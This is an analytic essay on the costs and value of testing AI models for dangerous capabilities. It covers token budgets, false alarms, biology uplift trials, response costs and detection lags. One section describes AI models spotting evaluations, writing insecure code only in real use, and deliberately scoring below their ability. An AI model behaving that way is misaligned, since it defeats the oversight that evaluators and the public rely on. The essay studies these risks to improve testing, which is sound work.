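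How long an evaluation needs to run depends on the task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared 289 hacking and software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones most like a real attack.

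The token budget also changes estimates of how capable the best models are. AISI calculated time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. Over six months, the horizon would grow about 17-fold if it doubled every 45 days, but only about 5-fold if it doubled every 80 days. Estimates of p for next year's model are therefore likely to be too low if they are based on low-budget scores.

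### From computing to detection

AISI measured success on tasks, not the probability of detecting a dangerous capability, but its results suggest that this probability would rise steadily with each doubling of spending and then plateau.

Suppose the $50,000 of computing in the illustrative test allows 20 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling adds five percentage points to the probability of detection. Suppose also that computing can't raise detection above 90%, because the remaining misses have other causes. The last column gives the net gain from the whole test at the break-even prior, with the false positive rate still at 10%.

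| Tokens per attempt | Computing cost | Probability of detection (1 − β) | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $6,250 | 65% | $25.4m |
| 5 million | $12,500 | 70% | $27.9m |
| 10 million | $25,000 | 75% | $30.3m |
| 20 million | $50,000 | 80% | $32.8m |
| 40 million | $100,000 | 85% | $35.2m |
| 80 million | $200,000 | 90% | $37.6m |
| 160 million | $400,000 | 90% | $37.4m |

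On this curve, the original test spends too little on computing. Spending another $150,000 would halve its misses and raise its net gain by nearly $5 million. Testing would also be worthwhile at priors up to 5.1%, rather than 2.6%.

Doubling the budget costs as much again as the tester has already spent on computing. The next doubling therefore pays if the computing bill so far is less than:

p × A × (increase in detection from the doubling)

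With a five-point increase, this comes to about $2.5 million at the break-even prior and about $440,000 at a prior of 0.11%, the lower end of the original testing range. In both cases the curve flattens first, at $200,000. For harms this large, testers should usually stop because more computing no longer reveals anything, rather than because of its cost.

At the break-even prior, a company that counted only 1% of the loss would spend only $12,500 on computing, and at that level the test misses 30% of dangerous models. If a law required the company to test but didn't specify a budget, the company could comply with this test.

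### Finding the plateau

Real testers don't know in advance where the curve flattens. A July 2026 METR note on measuring agents describes a common solution: report the score at a "practical plateau", the point where further spending adds less than some chosen amount. McFadyen and colleagues set that amount at one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. In the illustrative test, increasing computing from $50,000 to $500,000 would cost another $450,000, and one more point of detection would be worth about $500,000 at the break-even prior. So the rule would be about right if one more point of success meant one more point of detection, but testers using it would stop too early if the loss were larger and the prior were the same.

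AISI is working on a related idea that it calls a minimum informative budget. The tester keeps raising the budget until doing so no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. A failure above that budget is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least with those tools, because a failure below it may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. To save money, a tester could double the budget on only the few hardest tasks and continue if the model solves a new one.

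By this standard, 50 million tokens was not enough for AISI's short hacking tasks, since all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. New models also need a larger budget because they tend to keep improving for longer. Performance probably levels off once the budget is large enough. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found such a plateau in every release period it covered.

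A curve can also flatten because agents stop before using their full budget. On one benchmark in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), only 44% of runs were still active late in the budget, and those that had ended could not improve. On another, where the software prevented agents from stopping early, 31% to 43% of the gains models made between hours two and twelve came after hour six. Testers should check how much of the budget the agents used before accepting a plateau.

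Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the budget grows and then rises, and AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point. The cost at that point is a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but the budget there is a poor place to stop a safety test. On a curve through AISI's figures of 5% and 30%, the cost per success is lowest at just under 3 million tokens, where the model still fails 92% of the time. If a first success would reveal a $10 billion danger, it is worth paying far more than the average cost per success to find it.

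### Misses that money does not cure

In the illustrative curve, 10% of dangerous models pass no matter how much computing the tester buys. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions whose failure explains such misses. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be good enough stand-ins that a model which fails them can't do the dangerous thing. The evaluators must also have adequately drawn out the model's abilities.

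The second assumption is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a biology test measures whether a model can teach a novice a certain laboratory technique. If an attacker could order the technique's product from a supplier instead, a model that failed the test could still be dangerous, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, at least one would fail 27% of the time. If all of those failures led to misses, β couldn't fall below 27%. The test would still be worth running at the break-even prior, but no longer at priors above about 2%. A developer with a prior of 2.5% should then respond without waiting for the result.

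Spending on expertise can shrink some of these gaps. At the break-even prior, a $1 million review by outside specialists would roughly pay for itself on a single model if it removed two of the ten percentage points of misses. But nobody can plot how misses would fall as spending on such a review rises, because nobody knows how many dangers the specialists would fail to think of.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse. Evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the model is available, while computing gets cheaper.

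The standard is much higher for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out, or cause harm in a way no human has considered. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions in that case. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. This rule is much stricter than comparing expected costs, and it would probably stop work on many harmless models. Publishing the assumptions would be useful under either rule, because a funder could then judge how far to trust a negative result.

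More testing can completely fail to reveal a danger if a model behaves differently during tests. A model can do this without consciousness or intent. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, so more tests of the same kind would only have produced more clean results. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that AI models increasingly cheat and work out when someone is evaluating them.

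*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to analyse an example. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it if it never writes insecure code. The company initially assumes a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would write insecure code on purpose. The usefulness of the tests depends on how much the assistant can detect about its situation.

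| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | What 1,000 clean tests show |
|---|---|
| It writes insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks | The chance that the assistant is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000 |
| It can't tell tests from real use, and adjusts how often it writes insecure code | It has a 37% chance of passing, and would then leave about ten flaws in 10,000 uses |
| It can always tell tests from real use | Nothing, because it would pass every time |

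If real use often contains details that never appear in a test, a misaligned assistant can write secure code until it sees one of those details, and running more tests will not expose it. Kovařík and colleagues present such examples as simple illustrations, and this one concerns bad behaviour rather than hidden ability. Capability tests have the same problem, though, because a model could deliberately score below its ability. If 5% of capable models would recognise a test and do this, the miss rate β could not fall below 5%, however often the tester repeated the test.

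Spending might still help if it made tests harder to distinguish from real use. It is uncertain whether this would keep working, because a more capable model may help testers build realistic tests but may also be better at spotting them. For abilities people already understand, testers can also train the model on the task to bring out what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for abilities no human has, because nobody can supply the training examples.

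A developer can also miss fewer dangers without improving the test if it acts whenever a result leaves serious doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. In August 2026 OpenAI said that preliminary evaluations of its upcoming Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. Acting on such results catches more of the dangerous models but also causes more false alarms, as a lower cutoff score does.

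## False alarms and what they cost

When a danger is rare, most alarms are false, even with a fairly good test. At the break-even prior of 0.625%, ten models in 1,600 have the dangerous capability. The illustrative test flags eight of them and misses two. It also flags 159 of the 1,590 models that lack the capability, because its false positive rate is 10%. Only eight of the 167 alarms, or 4.8%, are true.

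Responding to every alarm can still be right. It would cost a developer $8.35 billion and prevent $64 billion of expected harm, or about $383 million for each $50 million response. If the loss, L, were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, each response would prevent only $38 million of expected harm, and the developer should ignore the alarms. With these error rates and this prior, an alarm justifies the response only if L is above about $1.3 billion.

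This policy would be hard to maintain. A developer that followed it would have an even chance that its first 14 alarms would all be false, and its managers would probably stop acting on alarms long before that. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. If a developer ignored half of its alarms at random, the illustrative test's net gain would fall from $32.8 million to $15.4 million.

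### Pricing the two kinds of error

A missed danger costs the illustrative developer $7.95 billion and a false alarm costs it $50 million, so one miss is as bad as 159 false alarms. Reducing the false-positive rate may still be worth more to a funder than reducing the miss rate by the same amount, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. An extra percentage point of false positives therefore affects many more models than an extra point of misses.

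| Prior probability | Cost of one more point of false positives | Cost of one more point of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $499,000 | $239,000 |
| 0.625% | $497,000 | $497,000 |
| 2% | $490,000 | $1,590,000 |

Below the break-even prior, it's worth paying more to reduce false alarms, and above it, to reduce misses.

People don't seem to follow this rule when they pay for warnings. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) describe an experiment with 207 people, mostly students. Each started with $25 and would lose $20 if a computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. They knew the chance of a black ball, which ranged from 10% to 50%, and said how much they would pay for a hint about the colour. The hint came from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a group whose makeup they could see. Some gremlins were honest, some always said black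 and some always said white, so participants could work out how often the hint would be wrong in each direction.

If the chance of a black ball was 10% and a hint never missed one but gave a false alarm for half of the white balls, following the hint would cost $2.75 on average. Doing nothing would cost $2, so the hint was worthless. When black balls were unlikely (10% or 20%), people overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints whose only errors were false alarms. They also didn't reduce their offers enough as the cost of false alarms rose. When black balls were more likely, they made the corresponding mistake with misses.

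Ugarov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many participants treated the two errors as the same. About a third said they based their decisions about protection on whether any gremlins were dishonest, or on how many were. Risk attitudes and mistakes in estimating probabilities explained only part of the pattern.

Funders of AI evaluations face much smaller probabilities and much larger losses than these participants did, and nobody tells them the error rates. If they make the same mistake, they will pay too much for tests that rarely miss a rare danger but raise many false alarms. Giving funders counts, such as eight true alarms out of 167, may help. Ugarov and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals made better decisions when they saw test results as expected frequencies.

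### Tests that are easier than the real task

Many false alarms come from tests that are easier than an attack. An exam tests only whether a model knows about a laboratory procedure, but an attacker has to carry it out. A model can therefore pass the exam and still be little help to the attacker. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass, and the false positive rate, α, rises.

The next table shows this for four illustrative tests, each costing $2 million, at the break-even prior.

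| Difficulty of the test | False positive rate | Miss rate | Chance that an alarm is true | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% | 4.8% | $32.8m |
| Easier | 40% | 5% | 1.5% | $25.3m |
| Very easy | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | $7.4m |
| Every model passes | 100% | 0% | 0.625% | −$2.0m |

A test easy enough for every model to pass never misses a dangerous one, but it is worthless because it can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Some biology exams may be nearly that easy for current models, which beat human experts on most of them, as Righetti noted for METR.

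Testers can make the questions more like real work. Existing tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what a scientist sees on an ordinary day. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, though interpreting an experiment is still easier than doing one.

Uplift trials can also be too easy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The novices did no laboratory work, so the trial could not show whether their plans would succeed. Those who used Beam scored lower than those who used Kimi K3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing Beam with an existing model was still sensible, because L should include only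 the harm that a new model adds.

### Two studies of novices

In February 2026, two groups of researchers published studies of how much AI helps novices with biology, and the results looked very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten without science or engineering backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer task, and the researchers chose at random who could use AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

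With AI, the novices' share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times as many. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the main scientific paper on the method removed much of AI's advantage. On most of the other tasks, the best model working alone beat the novices using AI, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of it.

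The other study was the trial with 153 novices, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $1.9 million. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Those with AI could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

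The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. People had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials and didn't fit together into a way of making a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

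| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of them reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after seeing the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

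The result surprised most forecasters. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it.

| Forecasters | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virology experts | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on an exam but overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. If the exam is much easier than the laboratory work, forecasters could make both mistakes by assuming that an AI that does well on the exam will also be helpful in the laboratory.

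Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a funder also cut the illustrative L by a third, the break-even prior would rise from 0.625% to 0.94%. A developer whose test had raised an alarm would still be right to respond, because the 4.8% chance that the alarm is true is well above 0.94%. If the developer had no further test to run, the trial could change decisions about models with priors between 0.625% and 0.94%.

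### Whether either study was wrong

Both studies can be right, because answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them complementary. Working scientists report a similar difference. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

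Using an exam score to predict success in the laboratory would be a mistake. If a developer in mid-2025 had concluded from the novices' scores that AI now let untrained people make viruses, the trial suggests this would have been a false alarm. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real effect.

A trial's power (1 − β) is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower. A separate calculation, not from Hong and colleagues, applies the trial's statistical test to its actual groups of 77 and 76 and assumes that 6.6% succeed without AI. If AI raised success by 15 percentage points, to 21.6%, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If AI doubled success to 13.2%, the chance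 would have been only about 29%. (Hong and colleagues put the power at 36% for a doubling of the odds.) A trial would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a doubling. If a funder had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a 15-point gain and a 90% chance of no effect, the trial would lower the chance of that gain to about 2%. If the funder had instead given a doubling a 10% chance, again with no effect as the only alternative, the trial would lower it only to about 8%.

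In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, doubling the number of people able to make a virus, with everything else unchanged, would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 4,000 a year. If each death is valued at $8.75 million, the extra deaths would cost $17.5 billion a year, more than the illustrative loss of $10 billion.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and did simpler versions of some tasks. But they also had only eight weeks and couldn't ask another person for help. Many made limited use of the AI, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Using AI more didn't predict success at growing cells, so limited use is unlikely to explain the whole result.

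In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation in transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Because newer models give more accurate advice, the trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than about those it tested, and a developer that relied on it now could miss a danger.

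### Novices or experts

A more basic objection is that both studies tested the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so AI may help experts with dangerous work well before it helps novices. If so, a trial with novices would detect the danger too late. Past attackers weren't all amateurs, either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science.

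The usual argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 experts and 100 million novices, and that AI raises the share of experts who could make a dangerous virus from 20% to 40%. That adds 20,000 capable people. Raising the share of novices by 0.02 percentage points would add just as many, and no affordable trial could detect an increase that small. The number of novices is therefore a good reason to worry about them, but it also means that a trial of novices can rule out very little.

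People between the two groups may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A novice could also use AI to design an experiment and pay a commercial laboratory to run it, largely avoiding the practical difficulties that stopped people in the trial. *From Protocol to Pipette* argues that researchers should test this next.

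Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for a known procedure, and that the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, which makes a small trial less precise. One remedy is to compare each expert's performance on similar tasks with and without AI. Until such trials exist, a funder should not count a negative result for novices as a negative result for experts.

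### What a response costs

The cost of a false alarm is the response cost, C, which has been $50 million so far. C covers more than building safeguards, as this illustrative breakdown shows.

| Part of C | Illustrative cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running safeguards | $5 million | Ten people for a year at $500,000 each |
| Extra computing | $15 million | Filters add 1.5% to a $1 billion computing bill |
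| Refusing legitimate requests | $10 million | One million refusals that cost users $10 each |
| Delay to release | $20 million | One week |

Only the first of these costs is mostly fixed. The costs of computing and refusals grow with the number of users, so a false alarm about a popular model costs more than one about a niche model. An average of $10 per refusal can also hide a few very expensive cases. Most people who are refused lose a few minutes, but a vaccine researcher may lose a week's work or switch to a less careful company's model.

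Righetti estimates that recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks took teams of engineers months to build. He recommends building such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Developers can then improve them with feedback from customers, which should reduce both their cost and the number of scientific questions that models wrongly refuse.

His argument holds under the illustrative numbers. If a developer started building safeguards only after an alarm and had to hold the model back for 16 weeks, the delay would cost $320 million at $20 million a week. The whole response would cost $350 million, only slightly less than the $383 million of harm it is expected to prevent. About 10% of models set off an alarm, so the expected cost of waiting is about $33 million per model. Building the safeguards in advance costs $5 million, and the developer can reuse them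 for later models.

A false alarm can be hard to identify even afterwards, as Anthropic's 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 shows. Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials contributed to this decision because novices had done notably better with the model's help on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. In Active Site's trial, participants could use Claude Opus 4 with its safety filters off, but AI did not significantly increase how many of them completed the core tasks.

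The trial doesn't show that Anthropic wasted its money, because it could easily have missed a doubling and didn't cover experts. Even if the model turns out to have been harmless, the decision could have been right. At a 1% chance that the model had the capability, the illustrative safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $80 million of harm.

The value of acting on an alarm also depends on how well the response works. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having had trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Few of them used Claude Opus 4, so this is weak evidence about its stricter protections. If a response prevented only 10% of the loss instead of 80%, acting on the illustrative alarm would prevent about $48 million of expected harm, slightly less than the $50 million it would cost. A developer with safeguards that weak should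 improve them before spending more on finding dangers.

**Withdrawal.** Taking a model off the market prevents more harm than adding safeguards but costs much more. Suppose withdrawal costs $500 million and prevents the entire $10 billion loss. After the illustrative alarm, safeguards prevent $383 million of expected harm for $50 million. Withdrawal would prevent another $96 million but cost another $450 million. It is the better choice only when the chance that the model has the capability is above 22.5%. After a single alarm, that chance is 4.8%, which justifies safeguards, but the developer should look for much stronger evidence before withdrawing the model.

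## What early detection is worth

The calculations so far have the developer respond at release or not at all. In practice a test can reveal a danger months before a model's release or months after it, and the date changes how much harm the response prevents. The value of getting a warning one month earlier is:

added monthly risk × loss that a prompt response would prevent

To apply this to the illustrative loss of $10 billion, suppose that a model with the dangerous capability stays on the market for 20 months and adds half a percentage point to the monthly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $500 million a month. The response prevents 80% of it, so responding a month earlier saves $400 million.

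That figure applies to a model that has the capability. At the break-even prior of 0.625%, with a test that detects 80% of dangerous models, getting the same result a month sooner is worth about $2 million per model tested, which is as much as the whole test costs.

### Building safeguards before the capability spreads

An early warning prevents no harm until the safeguards work, and they can take months to build. The safeguards stop helping once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, most likely from a model with published weights, which anyone can download and run. The table shows how much harm a response prevents if the safeguards take four months to build and the developer releases the model on schedule.

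| When the warning comes | No similar downloadable model appears | One appears 7 months after release | One appears 4 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before release | $8.0bn | $2.8bn | $1.6bn |
| 4 months before release | $8.0bn | $2.8bn | $1.6bn |
| 2 months before release | $7.2bn | $2.0bn | $0.8bn |
| At release | $6.4bn | $1.2bn | $0 |
| 3 months after release | $5.2bn | $0 | $0 |

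Each month of earlier warning is worth $400 million, but only within limits. The safeguards take four months to prepare, so a warning six months before release is worth no more than one four months before. If a downloadable model catches up four months after release, a warning at release comes too late for the safeguards to prevent anything, because they would be ready only when people could use the downloadable model instead.

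Fast spread also reduces the value of testing any one model, because L counts only the harm that model adds. If a similar downloadable model appears after four months, L falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. Testing is then worth its cost only if the prior is above about 0.56%, up from 0.11%.

The developer could instead hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. At the $20 million a week assumed earlier, a month's delay costs about $87 million. If the danger were certain, waiting would be much cheaper than $400 million of preventable harm, and an earlier warning would save the $87 million. If the danger is uncertain, waiting is worth the cost only if the chance that the model has the capability is above about 22%.

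### How fast capabilities spread

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each downloadable model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind on the day they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's task lengths.

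The lag in hacking ability may be a little longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest downloadable model at hacking, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing.

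Some of these lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a score with a private model before they release one. Testing that private model gives defenders extra time that the published lags don't include.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, a downloadable model could match it between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability.

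High prices can also slow the spread, but not for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needed $50,000 of computing would cost about $3,800 after one year and $300 after two. The price of a real attack may fall more slowly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall.

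Price is already a weak barrier to hacking with AI. In AISI's July comparison, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. For attackers who could afford any of these, the closed models' safeguards would be the main obstacle, so it matters a great deal when a downloadable model becomes as capable as the closed ones.

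### A model of detection lag

Testers also take time to detect that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out how this lag depends on where testers put their effort.

They place all dangers on a single scale, y, and order the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. An AI model fails every test above its true level. Below that level, testers detect its abilities at a rate r(y), called the test sensitivity. The chance of a detection in a very short stretch of the scale is r(y) times its length, so a higher rate means denser or better tests at that level.

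The testers' estimate is the highest level at which they detect anything. If the true level is y, the estimate can be x or lower only if the testers detect nothing between x and y. Multiplying together the chances of detecting nothing in each short stretch gives:

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the rate r is constant, testers will put an AI model that has reached level y below a threshold at level x with probability exp(−r(y − x)). For a model at level 7 and a threshold at level 5, that probability is 1.8% with a rate of 2 and 37% with a rate of 0.5.

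The formula also gives the bias, which is how far the estimate falls below the true level on average. Away from the bottom of the scale, the bias is about 1/r, which is half a level at a rate of 2 and two levels at a rate of 0.5.

In the paper's example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises one level per step of AI progress. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the lags that Bova and colleagues report. They then let the rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the money to build harder tests. The last column, which is not in their results, counts a complete miss as five steps.

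| Test sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected, in steps | Average steps undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |

The average lag falls when testing gets thinner, which looks like an improvement. It happens only because many of the slow detections have turned into misses. A funder should therefore never judge a set of tests by its average lag alone. If a step took a month, and the response began as soon as testers detected the crossing, the thinner testing would cost about $150 million with the stronger tests and $380 million with the weaker ones. (These costs apply when an AI model really does cross the threshold.)

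Moving all the effort to the other side of level 6 increases the lag by about one step, and testers see little sign of rising danger before the threshold. If they instead test only near their latest estimate, the bias grows over time, because that estimate was already too low. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers.

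In another simulation, funding for testing starts high and then falls as competition between developers intensifies. The early tests track the danger well for a while but stop tracking it as AI models near the threshold. A good record at lower levels of danger is therefore weak evidence that testers are ready for the next level.

The model assumes no false positives, which makes extra tests look better than they are. Ten independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm for 9.6% of harmless AI models, close to the illustrative rate of 10%. The paper also explains that r(y) is hard to work out from real evaluations, so the model is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting a date.

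### What a tight budget does to the lag

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) replaced the abstract scale with task length and used METR's data to simulate testing every three months from 2025 to 2030. In the simulation, the length of task that AI models complete half the time doubles about every seven months. Doubling the time a person would need for a task doubles its computing cost. A full evaluation runs from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. If money runs short, testers cut the hardest tasks first.

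In an illustrative set of ten tasks, each twice as long as the one before, the three longest account for 88% of the computing cost.

Bova set the capability threshold at 2 to the power of 20 seconds, which is about 291 hours, or 12 days without a break. (Some copies of the paper omit the superscript and show "220 seconds".) The simulation then compared two ways of scoring the same results.

The simpler method adds up the AI model's successes and gives harder tasks more weight. Suppose the ten illustrative tasks are worth 1 to 10 points, for a total of 55, and developers set the danger threshold at 30. If testers cut the three hardest tasks, which are worth 27 points, a model that solved all the others would score only 28, so no model could reach the threshold. In Bova's simulation, the weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. Smaller budgets delayed detection and made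 it more likely that testers would never detect the crossing.

METR's method fits an S-shaped logistic curve to show how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then uses it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. This can work even when nobody has tested tasks that long. For example, if a model completes 90% of 32-hour tasks and 80% of 64-hour tasks, the curve through those points reaches 50% at about 209 hours. In the simulation, this method showed no substantial lag, even with large budget cuts.

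The comparison somewhat favors the fitted curve, because Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve. Real abilities can jump, as they did on Zero Energy, and a smooth curve through easier tasks might not predict such a jump. The method also needs data on how long each task takes humans, which METR has found expensive to collect. Still, it is an easy improvement for testers who already have those data, and Bova recommends it where appropriate.

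Testing every three months may also be too slow now. With a doubling time of seven months, task lengths grow by about a third between tests. In AISI's hacking results at the larger token budget, task lengths doubled every 40 to 50 days, or roughly quadrupled in three months. A result that put an AI model safely below the threshold could be badly out of date by the next test.

### Keeping options open

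Two economics papers from 1974 showed how a choice made under uncertainty should change when one of the options can't be undone: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Developing it destroys it for good, whereas preserving it leaves the choice open. If people will learn more about the area's value later, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit option value. Henry showed that people who plan as if the average outcome were certain will choose the irreversible course too often.

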